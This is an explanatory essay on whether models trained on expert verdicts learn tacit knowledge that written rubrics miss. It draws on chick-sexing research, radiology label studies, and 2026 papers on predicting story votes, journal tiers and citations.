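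The information raters see matters as well as the question they are asked. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays for a list of diseases, using the images alone. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the written reports on these X-rays without looking at the images. Doctors write such reports with the patient's history in mind, so they may include only what matters for treatment.

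The researchers then scored a range of models against each set of labels. The choice of labels changed the models' scores and ranking, and for some diseases the model that came first on one set did badly on the other. The measure was again the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on how common each disease is in the labels, so the scores can't have shifted merely because one set recorded more disease. A hospital choosing between these models would first have to decide whether it wants a model to find what is visible in the image or what a doctor would have put in the report.

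## What a model can learn that the experts cannot state

An examiner's mark can depend on something she has never put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) use two categories of tacit knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins. Bodily tacit knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world, and a person holds it in her muscles and senses, as a cyclist does her balance. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a group and belongs to the group. It includes knowing which phrases have become clichés and how to write a love letter that its reader will believe. The group keeps changing what counts as stale or sincere, so any written rules would soon need revising.

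Essay marking presumably relies mostly on collective knowledge. Experts also know things they could state but never have, because nobody has asked the right question. An examiner who gives an essay an 8 and can't say why may be relying on either kind of knowledge. This matters to the board because a good interviewer could turn what she hasn't been asked about into a rubric, but could do much less with knowledge that is truly tacit.

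### Chick sexing

The usual example of tacit expertise is the sorting of day-old chicks. Egg producers want to remove the males before paying to feed them, but male and female chicks look almost identical. In the popular version of the story, told in an essay about Olympic judging from the media company CAFE, expert sexers in Japan could sort 800 chicks an hour with 98% accuracy but couldn't explain how. Trainees couldn't learn the skill from lectures, diagrams or rules. Instead, each trainee stood beside a master, picked up a chick and guessed its sex, and the master said yes or no. After thousands of chicks, the trainee had become an expert but couldn't explain the skill either.

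Like this trainee, a learned judge gets items and verdicts without reasons. Parts of the story are true. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professional sexers with 18 to 36 years of experience. The sexers had learned by sexing live birds that experts then checked, and none recalled seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. On average, they estimated that it had taken them 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and over three years to reach their best. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes a sexer who said of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

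Instructors could teach chick sexing at least partly in words. CAFE cites Horsey for the claim that nobody could, but Horsey writes that instructors showed trainees rare and confusing examples and pointed out the telling cues. The sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar met remembered less instruction than that, but they knew to look at the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

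Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of pictures. He and Shiffrar found it with the help of Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years and who circled the important part of each picture. The bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females.

Biederman and Shiffrar put this on a single sheet with a few drawings and tested it on 36 students and academics who had no experience with chicks. The test had 18 pictures, half of them of males. The novices got 60.5% right without help. Half of them then read the sheet, which took about a minute, and got 84% right on a second attempt. The other half, who repeated the test without the sheet, did slightly worse than before. The five professionals averaged 72%.

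That doesn't mean the novices had become better sexers than the professionals, because the pictures showed unusually difficult birds, and one of them misled all five professionals. A sexer with a live chick can also squeeze the bead to see its shape better, and has to expose it quickly without hurting the bird, a physical skill that reading doesn't teach. Even so, the novices learned in a minute of reading much of the visual skill that experts had spent months or years acquiring. The experts had seemed unable to state that skill mainly because nobody had helped them put it into words.

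Horsey argues more generally that experts who feel they recognise something in a single glance are combining separate cues without noticing. Readers feel that they take in whole words, but when asked whether a word names a flower, they often accept "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have turned the letters into sounds. Bird-watchers say they know a species by its overall look, which they call its "jizz". Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species without its tail. If he is right, a model could learn the same cues from examples, but a patient researcher could also write them down.

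Chick sexers could settle a disagreement by cutting the bird open, so their training corrected them against its actual sex. Essays have no equivalent test, so an examination board can only correct a model against examiners' marks.

### Why a model might learn what nobody has stated

A model trained on experts' judgements can learn things that no set of rules would teach it. Rules contain only what somebody has managed to state, while the judgements also reflect what the experts know but haven't stated.

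Rules contain only what somebody has stated, but readers add their own knowledge when they apply them. If a rubric calls for a story to have a distinctive voice, a prompted judge whose general training included millions of stories can apply that criterion far better than the words alone would allow. As the chick sexers show, experts can also state many more rules very quickly once somebody questions them well.

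Judgements probably reflect unstated knowledge, since chick sexers classified many birds correctly without being able to say how. But judgements also reflect everything else that influenced the person. A story may collect votes because its author posted it at a busy time of day, and no one can tell from the vote count which influence produced the votes.

A model can sometimes learn the part of a standard that experts cannot state. Suppose the board's examiners unknowingly reward essays whose ending changes the meaning of the opening. Two essays meet every criterion in the rubric equally well, but only one has such an ending, and the examiners give it the higher mark. A model given only the rubric scores has to give both essays the same mark, but a model given the full text can reduce its error by learning the difference, even if nobody has named it. It will succeed only if it can represent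 the feature, has enough examples, and doesn't find an easier feature that predicts the marks equally well.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned something the experts cannot state. They collect as many good criteria as possible, train one model on the criterion scores and another on the full texts, and compare the two models' predictions.

### Programs, rubrics and a trained model on 42 tasks

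Spangher and colleagues ran this test on 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They used 317 million judgements that people had already made, rather than asking for new ratings. Most of these aren't expert judgements. Only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest are totals of votes, likes and other signs of interest.

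The researchers built 42 prediction tasks from this material. In some, a gatekeeper accepts or rejects each text, such as when a patent office grants an application. In others, experts select the best from a pool, such as when a jury awards a prize for a paper. In the rest, a community votes, and citations of scientific papers count as votes.

The researchers trained three models for each task. The program model uses only scores that a deterministic program can compute, such as how many tests a code change fixes or breaks. The rubric model adds written criteria, which a language model scores. One criterion for proofs is whether every inference is warranted, and one for stories is whether the rhythm holds when someone reads them aloud. The full model is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, trained on the texts with the criterion scores attached. If a version without the attached scores did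 better, they reported that version instead, which may favour the full model slightly.

The measure is again the area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5. The "articulability gap" is the full model's score minus the rubric model's, and the "verifiability gap" is the rubric model's score minus the program model's.

A large articulability gap means little if the rubric is poor, so the researchers used four automatic methods to generate criteria. In one, they showed a language model texts with their outcomes and asked for criteria that would predict the outcomes. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They then revised the instructions for scoring each criterion until further revision stopped helping.

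To estimate the value of criteria that the search had missed, they adapted a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Let G be the accuracy gained in the last round of the search, and let μ be the share of that round's proposals that nobody had proposed before. The criteria still missing should then add at most about

G × μ / (1 − μ).

This is the sum of Gμ, Gμ², Gμ³ and so on, which is what further rounds would add if each gained only a fraction μ of what the previous round did. If the last round gained 0.004 and a quarter of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would add about 0.001. The researchers tested the formula by applying it at 30 earlier points in their searches, and the later gains never exceeded the estimate. But the formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. A search could miss a rare and very valuable criterion,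 as Biederman missed the shape of the bead for almost twenty years.

The full model could also score well by relying on spurious features, which predict success without being part of the quality of the work. The researchers checked whether the model could still predict the outcome from scrambled text, and whether a feature merely accompanied something popular. For instance, if horror prompts attract more votes and more first-person stories, first-person narration will predict votes without causing them. A language model gave the final opinion on whether a feature was spurious. To reduce the effect of spurious features, the researchers compared texts only with others that shared the feature, deleted giveaway passages such as signatures, or subtracted the part of each model's score that the spurious features predicted.

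To check their tests, Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the unsuccessful ones, and the tests detected this artificial clue. Real cases are harder to decide. If good stories need some length, removing the effect of length also removes a little of the quality. The researchers acknowledge that every such correction changes what the model is predicting.

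### Story votes in numbers

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post short stories in answer to a prompt, and readers vote on them. The results for predicting which stories did well were:

| Model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Rubric model, 8 criteria | 0.607 |
| Rubric model, 144 criteria | 0.665 |
| Rubric model, estimated limit with more criteria | 0.668 |
| Rubric model that can also use spurious features | 0.69 |
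| Full model, before correction for spurious features | 0.79 |
| Full model, estimated limit after correction | 0.73 |

Given one popular and one unpopular story, the rubric model picks the popular one about 67% of the time and the corrected full model about 73% of the time. The correction removes about half of the original gap between the two models. The 73% figure is an extrapolation. Removing 70 spurious features lowered the full model's result by 5 percentage points, and the researchers expect it to settle at 73%.

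Spangher and colleagues also report that written criteria account for only 57% of the full model's advantage over guessing on these stories. This matches the uncorrected result (0.165 / 0.29 ≈ 0.57). With the full model's corrected score of 0.73, the share rises to about 72% (0.165 / 0.23), which reduces the unstated part from 43% to about 28%.

The researchers also tried to close the gap by improving the rubric model. Other ways of combining the criterion scores made no difference. They estimated that better instructions would add at most 0.05 on any task, and a better judge at most 0.031. Those gains aren't small compared with a corrected gap of about 0.065, but the researchers report that even their best projected rubric model scored below the full model on every task.

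They also used the criteria to reproduce the full model's ranking, but the result correlated with the original at only 0.56. Giving the rubric model the part of the ranking that the criteria missed raised its result from 0.665 to 0.773. This comparison used the full model that scored 0.79, so some of what the criteria missed may be spurious too.

### How much depends on the reader of the rubric

Written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the full model's advantage over guessing in mathematics, coding, law and journalism, and for 61 to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. On individual tasks, the gap reached 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Programs alone did much worse in some fields. On a mathematics forum, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, scoring 0.55 or below, while written criteria such as a brief and clear argument scored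 about 0.65. Perhaps most answers were correct, so askers chose among them on other grounds.

The results for humour surprised the researchers. Programs captured little of it, but written criteria accounted for about 85% of what the full model could predict about votes on jokes. The two strongest criteria were misdirection and "virality/shareability". The second barely states a standard, because the judge has to guess how other people will react. To score a joke on it, a language model has to use what it learned about jokes in its general training.

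Spangher and colleagues argue that written criteria drawn from a collection of texts can't hold more information than the texts themselves. That is true of the words, but the judge applying the criteria also brings background knowledge, which slightly weakens the reasoning behind the comparison between the rubric model and the full model. A reader who had never heard a joke would get much less from the same rubric. The rubric model may therefore contain a good deal of tacit knowledge, and the gap between it and the full model measures only what the full model learned beyond the criteria and the judge's background knowledge combined.

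### Expert selections and community votes

Connoisseurs' choices were the easiest to put into words in these tasks, though one would expect them to be the hardest. Community votes were the hardest. Differences this large between the three types of judgement would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. In fiction, the rubric model predicted experts' best-of lists as well as the full model did, but it was clearly worse at predicting votes on r/WritingPrompts. In academia the order was the same but the differences were small. Written criteria accounted for 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The full model's advantage over the rubric model also tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks.

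Spangher and colleagues think this fits Collins's collective knowledge, which belongs to large groups and changes too often for anyone to write down. Another possible explanation is that members of a prize jury favour work whose merits they can state, because they have to defend their choice in discussion. Votes also depend on who happened to see a text, and the corrections may not have removed all of that effect. The difficulty of predicting expert selections, which was often high for any model, could also matter, though the researchers found almost no relation between a task's predictability and the relative size of its gap. The 28 tasks differ in too many ways for one correlation to show which explanation is right.

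The pattern is mildly encouraging for using rubrics to train a model on expert judgements, because the judgements with the largest unstated part were those least clearly made by experts.

### What the written criteria missed

Two annotators looked at 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the rubric model didn't, and described what set them apart from texts the two models rated similarly. In 62% of the texts, they pointed to qualities of the text itself, most often clear writing or a twist. In 22%, they found that the text stood out from the others, usually because it was novel. They could name these qualities but often couldn't describe them further. New criteria based on their observations closed no more than 0.025 of the gap between the two models.

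Novelty is a special case because nobody can judge it without having read other texts, however well the word is explained. The judge behind the rubric model reads one text at a time, while the full model has seen thousands of others in training. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore exist because the judge lacked information, which the developers could supply by showing it other texts.

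The gap affects which items a model selects. In 16 tasks, people had chosen among several texts, such as the answers to one question. The full model's first choice matched theirs more often than the rubric model's did in 13 of those tasks. When the two models disagreed about citations, the full model picked the right paper 4.4 times as often as the rubric model. For stories, the ratio was only 1.5. A small average gap doesn't guarantee good selections, because accuracy matters more when the candidates are close. On the mathematics forum, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but using the rubric model instead of the full model lost more correct choices for accepted answers.

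The researchers then compared the models on machine-written text. For each prompt they generated 18 candidate stories, using three language models and six styles of instruction, and added the human-written stories. On average, the full model's top-ranked story came at about the 70th percentile of the rubric model's ranking, while the rubric model's top-ranked story came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Selecting by the written criteria therefore gave up more in the full model's ranking than selecting by the full model gave up in the rubric model's.

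This asymmetry results partly from the design, since the full model has access to the criterion scores but the rubric model has no access to whatever else the full model uses. Nobody asked people which generated texts they preferred, so both models could be wrong.

The models' preferences differed in a recognisable way. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubric model ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the full model ranked first a first-person account with no dialogue. Each ranked the other's top story around tenth of 22. Over 7,236 generated stories, the rubric model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. These qualities all have names, and rhythm was already among the rubric's strongest criteria. Getting a judge to apply these terms as readers do seems harder than finding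 the terms.

### Why the gap may not be tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge. They identified it only by ruling out other explanations, and failing to find the right criterion doesn't prove that none exists. They also can't say whether any tacit knowledge in the gap is bodily or collective.

No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and the chick-sexing case suggests this is its most serious omission. Biederman and Shiffrar got their rule by asking an expert where to look. An experienced fiction editor, questioned in the same way, might supply criteria that a language model comparing texts would never propose. The estimate of missing criteria doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what more searching of the same kind would find.

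The study also doesn't separate shared preferences from differences between individuals. Doing so requires knowing who made each judgement, which the researchers know only for peer review. Some of what the full model learned could therefore be the taste of particular editors or groups of voters. The outcomes are also imperfect signs of quality, since citations measure attention and software maintainers may reject good code that doesn't fit their plans. Each full model comes from a single training run, so the results for the smaller tasks are uncertain.

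### Verdicts without the practice behind them

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, doubt that experts' verdicts capture their most important knowledge. They distinguish "know-what", the conclusion an expert can write down, from "know-how", the practices she uses to reach it. A label may record that a radiologist called a lump malignant, but not that she compared the image with last year's, read the patient's history and talked to a colleague.

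Researchers spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a large American hospital as it evaluated five AI tools. They sat in on 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews with the doctors in charge. The tools' developers had reported high accuracy for all five, but when the doctors tried them on the hospital's own cases, none met their expectations.

| Tool | Reported score (1 is perfect) | Labels behind that score | Labels in the hospital's trial | Did the hospital go on with it? |
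|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Yes |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Yes |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists | Yes |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
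| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

The doctors first asked what was wrong with the tools, then questioned their own labels. The brain tool had included half the scalp in a tumour. When the doctors projected one of their own outlines on the screen, they found patchy areas in it and disagreed about where the edges should be, because their field has several standards for drawing them. In the mammogram study, radiologists had judged each image without the patient's earlier ones so that they and the tool would have the same evidence, although in ordinary practice failing to look at earlier images counts as malpractice. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and none of the patient's clinical details.

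Expert know-how can be lost when a model sees less than the expert did. Suppose two mammograms show the same small shadow. In one patient it has been there unchanged for five years, and in the other it is new. A radiologist with the earlier images calls the old shadow harmless and the new one suspicious. A model that sees only the current images receives opposite labels for identical inputs, so the best it can do is give each shadow a 50% chance of being suspicious. The radiologist's practice of comparing images affected the labels, but the model can't distinguish that effect from noise. If she had labelled the current images without the earlier ones, this practice wouldn't have affected the labels at all. More labels of the same kind won't help in either case, though giving the model the earlier images might.

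The objection is therefore strongest where experts use evidence that the model never receives. Someone voting on a short story reads much the same text as the model does. But a news editor choosing among press releases also knows what else happened that day, and a model that reads only the press releases can't learn how she uses that knowledge.

The hospital's disappointing trials are weaker evidence for this objection than they look. The two breast tools also disappointed, even though their reported scores were based largely on biopsies and later diagnoses rather than radiologists' first readings. Differences in patients, equipment and local standards could explain much of the drop, as could errors in the hospital's own labels, most of which came from one or two doctors. The study also covers only one department, and the tools it tested are now at least seven years old.

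The department's decisions depended on how it would use each tool. It continued with the brain and bone-age tools partly because its own methods were so unsettled that even a flawed tool might improve them. The chest tool only moved urgent cases up the queue, so radiologists would still examine every image as thoroughly as before. With the breast tools, the doctors had no satisfactory way to decide which was wrong when the tool and a radiologist disagreed.

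### Predicting a verdict and having the knowledge

If a model predicts experts' verdicts on new work better than the best set of written criteria does, it has learned something about those verdicts that the criteria leave out. This may be the experts' unstated knowledge, a bias they share, or a shortcut, meaning a feature that merely correlates with quality.

Experts can also do things that predicting verdicts doesn't require. A radiologist can recognise that an image isn't enough and order another test. When an editor tires of a fashion in short stories and stops rewarding it, other editors may follow, and the standard changes. A trained model keeps applying the standard from the years its data came from until somebody retrains it. This limitation matters most for collective knowledge, which members of a group keep up to date by taking part in it.

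After a minute of reading, the novices in the chick-sexing experiment scored well and tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. Across the pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two random halves of the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar still thought it highly unlikely that their novices could have matched the professionals at a hatchery, where they would have had to pick up a live chick and find the bead. A learned judge with similar results might also lack part of the experts' skill.

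## Learning a field's standard from its record of decisions

Few scientific reviewers are as reliable as the masters who taught trainee chick sexers, who were almost always right. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues. Across 48 studies, it found that agreement between journal reviewers had a kappa of only 0.17. The paper also cites research that found neither seniority nor editorial experience makes reviewers more reliable. Yet the members of a field mostly agree on which journals are the best. Psychologists know that *Psychological Science* ranks above *Psychological Reports*, for example, even though they may have no idea whether a reviewer will like their paper.

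These two facts are compatible. If we treat the kappa as a rough reliability, the average of three reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.38, which is still low but more than twice that of a single reviewer. The journal where a paper ends up also reflects more than one set of reviews. Its authors chose where to send it, and if an editor rejected it, they probably tried a less selective journal next. Each placement is still noisy, but a model trained on thousands of them could learn what the papers at each level tend to have in common, and so learn a standard that no single reviewer could have taught it reliably. Gong and colleagues call such records "institutional traces" and think they contain collective tacit knowledge.

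### Predicting a journal's tier from a pitch

Gong and colleagues tested this in eight social sciences. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, for example, they rated the *Academy of Management Journal* exceptional and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* limited. A language model then reduced each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words covering the problem, the gap in earlier research, the question, the approach and the claimed contribution. The pitch leaves out the results, the authors and the journal. Each pitch has the same tier as the journal that published the article.

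The researchers fine-tuned small language models separately for each field. The training sets ranged from 2,094 pitches in sociology to 5,593 in economics. Each model reads a pitch and returns one word, the tier, and training raises the probability it gives to the correct word. The researchers tested the models on articles published after June 2025, using 120 in management and 200 in each other field, split equally among the tiers so that guessing would score 25%. Training three models in all eight fields cost about $80 in OpenAI fees and took 72 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

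| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

The scores in the first column are slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best model for each field by its score on the test itself. In sociology, the other two models reached only 54% and 51%. But training raised the score in all 24 combinations of model and field, by 35 percentage points on average. Models can clearly learn something from a few thousand examples in the record.

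### Editors, junior researchers and prompted models

In management, the researchers also gave the test to people. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each, an average of 3.2 ratings per pitch. Another 174 junior researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, supplied about 21 ratings per pitch. Individual experts chose the right tier 36.2% of the time and individual juniors 31.7%. The experts' majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches that had a clear winner, and the juniors' on 40.8%. The best fine-tuned model, with four billion parameters, reached 59.2%. Eleven leading models of March 2026, since replaced by newer ones, averaged 31.1% when prompted with criteria for novelty and usefulness.

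The experts gave only three ratings per pitch, and they tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. Leaving out the ties helped the experts, since their vote was right on 37 pitches and the model was right on 71. A larger expert panel might have done better, but the juniors' result suggests that it would not have closed the gap, because their vote stayed near 41% with seven times as many ratings per pitch.

The experts also answered a different question from the one the model had learned to answer. The survey asked them to rate the quality of each idea, but the researchers marked their ratings against the tier of the journal that published it. An editor who correctly thought that a top journal had published a mediocre idea would have been marked wrong. The model had seen 4,479 pitches with their tiers, while the experts had to guess how good an idea must be to count as "top" rather than "top minus". Their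 disagreements suggest that they drew the lines between tiers in different places. Their agreement on exact categories was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.047, but Krippendorff's alpha, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.307.

Prompted models had the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier. A judge able to rank all 120 pitches perfectly would still score only 25% if it called every one strong. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They gave a model two management pitches from different tiers and asked it to pick the one from the higher tier.

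| Model | Naming the tier (chance 25%) | Choosing between two pitches (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | about 25% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 31.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 77.3% |

Gong and colleagues conclude from the first column that general ability "did not confer evaluative discrimination" on their benchmark, but the second column makes that hard to accept. Models that seemed to be guessing picked the better-placed pitch in a pair more than three-quarters of the time. Training improved on this by six to eight points, a real gain but much smaller than the one in the headline figures. Most of what the models lacked was knowledge of where the boundaries lie. The experts never took the test with pairs, where they might have come much closer to the fine-tuned model.

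### Confidence

A fine-tuned model also gives a probability for each of the four tiers, and the highest can serve as its confidence. In every field, the models were more confident on average when they were right than when they were wrong. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6%, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. The experts' confidence did not predict whether they were right. Gong and colleagues therefore propose using the models for triage, so that human reviewers can concentrate on the uncertain cases.

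That requires the stated probabilities to be roughly accurate. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping predictions of similar confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were correct, and averaging the gaps. A model that was 80% sure of a set of predictions and right about 70% of them would have an error of 0.10. GPT-4.1-nano, the best calibrated of the fine-tuned models, averaged 0.092 across the eight fields, while GPT-5.5 without this training was extremely overconfident, at 0.626. But the model with the record score in management had an error of 0.358 there. Its confidence was still somewhat higher when it was right, so it could rank pitches usefully, but its percentages were too inaccurate to take literally.

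### Training with and without written reasoning

The researchers also trained models in management by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and names a tier, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. This version scored 40.3%, far below the 55.0 to 59.2% of the models trained directly on the labels. In a separate comparison without any training, GPT-5.5 did no better when it reasoned at length (31.2%) than when it answered at once (32.3%). Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgement is hard to break into steps, so a model learns it better from examples than from arguments.

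Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because the two methods also had different goals. Direct training rewarded only the exact tier. The reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for the exact tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one. If all four tiers were equally likely, naming a middle tier would earn 0.40 on average and naming the top or bottom would earn 0.325, so the reward favoured middle answers and the test did not. The model also received no reward when its reasoning pointed to one tier and its answer to another. A different reward might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

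### Whether the model has learned taste

A high score on this test shows that a model can predict where an article appeared. Gong and colleagues say that the tier is a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of merit. Weak articles get the same label as strong ones in the same journal. An excellent idea may appear in a modest journal because the study was badly done or its author was in a hurry. The record may also reflect the field's prejudices, such as a preference for small advances over new directions.

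A pitch's topic may also reveal its tier, since journals specialise. In psychology, where the models did best, the strong tier has only four journals, including the *Journal of Environmental Psychology* and *Psychological Methods*. The fair tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies* and the *Psychology of Women Quarterly*, and the limited tier *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model that learned to call pitches about happiness fair and pitches about statistical methods strong would get many right without judging their quality. Two of the four journals in the exceptional tier mainly publish reviews of earlier research, which are also easy to recognise from a summary. These clues could explain much of the high score in psychology, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the field's standardised way of writing papers.

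The results in economics fit this explanation. The exceptional tier consists of five general journals, while the lower tiers contain titles such as *Agricultural Economics* and the *Journal of Economic History*. The best model identified 80% of the limited pitches and 74% of the fair ones but only 46% of the exceptional ones. Its "fair" ratings were correct 97% of the time, but its "strong" ratings were correct less than half the time. The model did best where a pitch's subject could help most, and had trouble with the distinction economists care about most, between the top five journals and the next tier.

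Style may help the model as well. The instructions for writing the pitches require keeping the authors' key terms and degree of certainty. Gong and colleagues say the methods were removed, but one sample pitch mentions a two-by-two experiment and another mentions a three-wave survey. If the best journals favour certain designs, a model can learn to use them as a cue.

The researchers give several arguments that the models learned more than surface clues. They point out that untrained models score near chance, and say that this could not happen if such clues were enough. But an untrained model has no information about which clues go with which label, such as that this benchmark counts happiness research as fair. It would learn that from training on the labels. The researchers also note that three different models did well in the same fields and badly in the same fields. This shows that the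 signal is in the data and not in one model's quirks, but a subject clue would be in the data too.

Three of their experiments are more informative:

- Cutting each management pitch to 40 to 60 words lowered the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it did not depend much on long theoretical framing. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it apparently did. A short pitch still states its subject.
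- A model trained only on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new ones, compared with 58.3% after training on recent articles. It called about 50% too many pitches exceptional, perhaps because the top journals have become more selective. Whatever it learned lasts for years, as a journal's range of subjects also does.
- GPT-4.1 trained on management averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, and the smaller models 32 to 33%. Very little of what they learned was a general sense of a good idea in social science.

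Because the test used recent articles, the fine-tuned models are unlikely to have memorised where each one appeared. None of the controls compares pitches on the same subject, which would most directly separate taste from topic.

There is also some evidence that the model and the experts relied on different things. On the 89 pitches with a clear expert verdict, the experts, a pair of fine-tuned models working together, or both were right 77.5% of the time. The pair scored 60.8% on the full test. If it did about as well on those 89 pitches, the combined figure would be about 77% even if the pair's successes were unrelated to the experts'. With only three votes per pitch, noise in the experts' verdict could hide a shared standard, but a model that had learned what these editors value should have tended to succeed on the same pitches as they did.

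### Citations as the verdict

Tong and colleagues used a different part of the record, citations, to decide which of two papers from the same field and period was better. A pair entered the training data only if the papers differed by at least eight citations and the less cited one had at least 30% fewer. Papers with 10 and 20 citations qualify, for example, but papers with 100 and 120 don't. For the main test they raised the thresholds to 32 citations and 50%, which excluded pairs with closer citation counts.

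The model, called Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On the test, an answer counts as correct only if the model chooses the same paper when the order is reversed. This matters because small models often pick whichever paper comes first. One small model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after, so much of its gain probably came from learning to ignore the order.

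The strongest version started from a model with 30 billion parameters and rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training, and on 1,000 pairs a gap that small could be chance. On papers from 2025, all newer than the training data, the trained judge scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. On 160 pairs of biology papers from a different archive, the gain from training on all the fields was smaller, from 65.0% to 70.6%.

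Reinforcement learning with written reasoning worked well for Tong and colleagues, though Gong and colleagues found it much worse than direct training. Tong and colleagues had far more data, and their model only had to choose between two papers, which doesn't require knowing where any boundary lies. They didn't compare their judge with a directly trained one, so it might have done even better without the reasoning.

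Their controls address some of the clues that the journal study did not rule out. One set of 541 pairs matched papers connected to the same computer scientist, from the same quarter and subject category, so a famous name or university could not decide the answer. Another set of 245 pairs matched papers whose titles and abstracts were close in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets. The judge had therefore learned more than which authors and broad topics attract citations, though it could still have learned which problems within a topic were in fashion.

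### Attention and merit

The main objection to citations is that they measure attention. A paper on a crowded problem has more possible citers than an equally good paper on a neglected one, and a useful dataset may collect more citations than a deep result. Gong and colleagues add that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige. They prefer the decision to publish, because editors make it without knowing any of this. However, their own labels are not independent of citations, because they checked the experts' tiers in seven of the eight fields against measures of journal quality that included citation counts.

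Tong and colleagues ask their judge directly which of two papers has more citations, and its reasoning resembles a forecaster's. In one case it chose a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation methods stay relevant for longer than data pipelines, which change often. That argument, which a good scientist might also make, is about future use and hardly addresses whether either paper is right.

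The researchers then tested the judge on two other verdicts. One was Altmetric's score, which tracks mentions in the news, on social media and in policy documents. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.3%, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a judge that had learned only to predict attention should also do well on this test. The other was the average rating that reviewers gave to submissions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Here accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, which is better evidence, since the reviewers gave their ratings without waiting for citations. The pairs were very easy, though. The researchers kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers, after removing those on which the reviewers disagreed most, and the typical gap was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The result shows that citations and reviewers agree about obvious cases, but they may not agree about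 difficult ones, where taste matters more.

### Ideas generated under the judge's guidance

Tong and colleagues also used a judge as a reward model to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. If there are four ideas, one that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 0.67.

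Three language models then voted on pairs of ideas, one from the trained model and one from the same model before training. The trained model's idea won 81.5% of the time. Most of that gain did not depend on citations, because a model rewarded by an untrained judge still won 73.0% of the time. The trained judge added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points when the starting papers came from later in the year.

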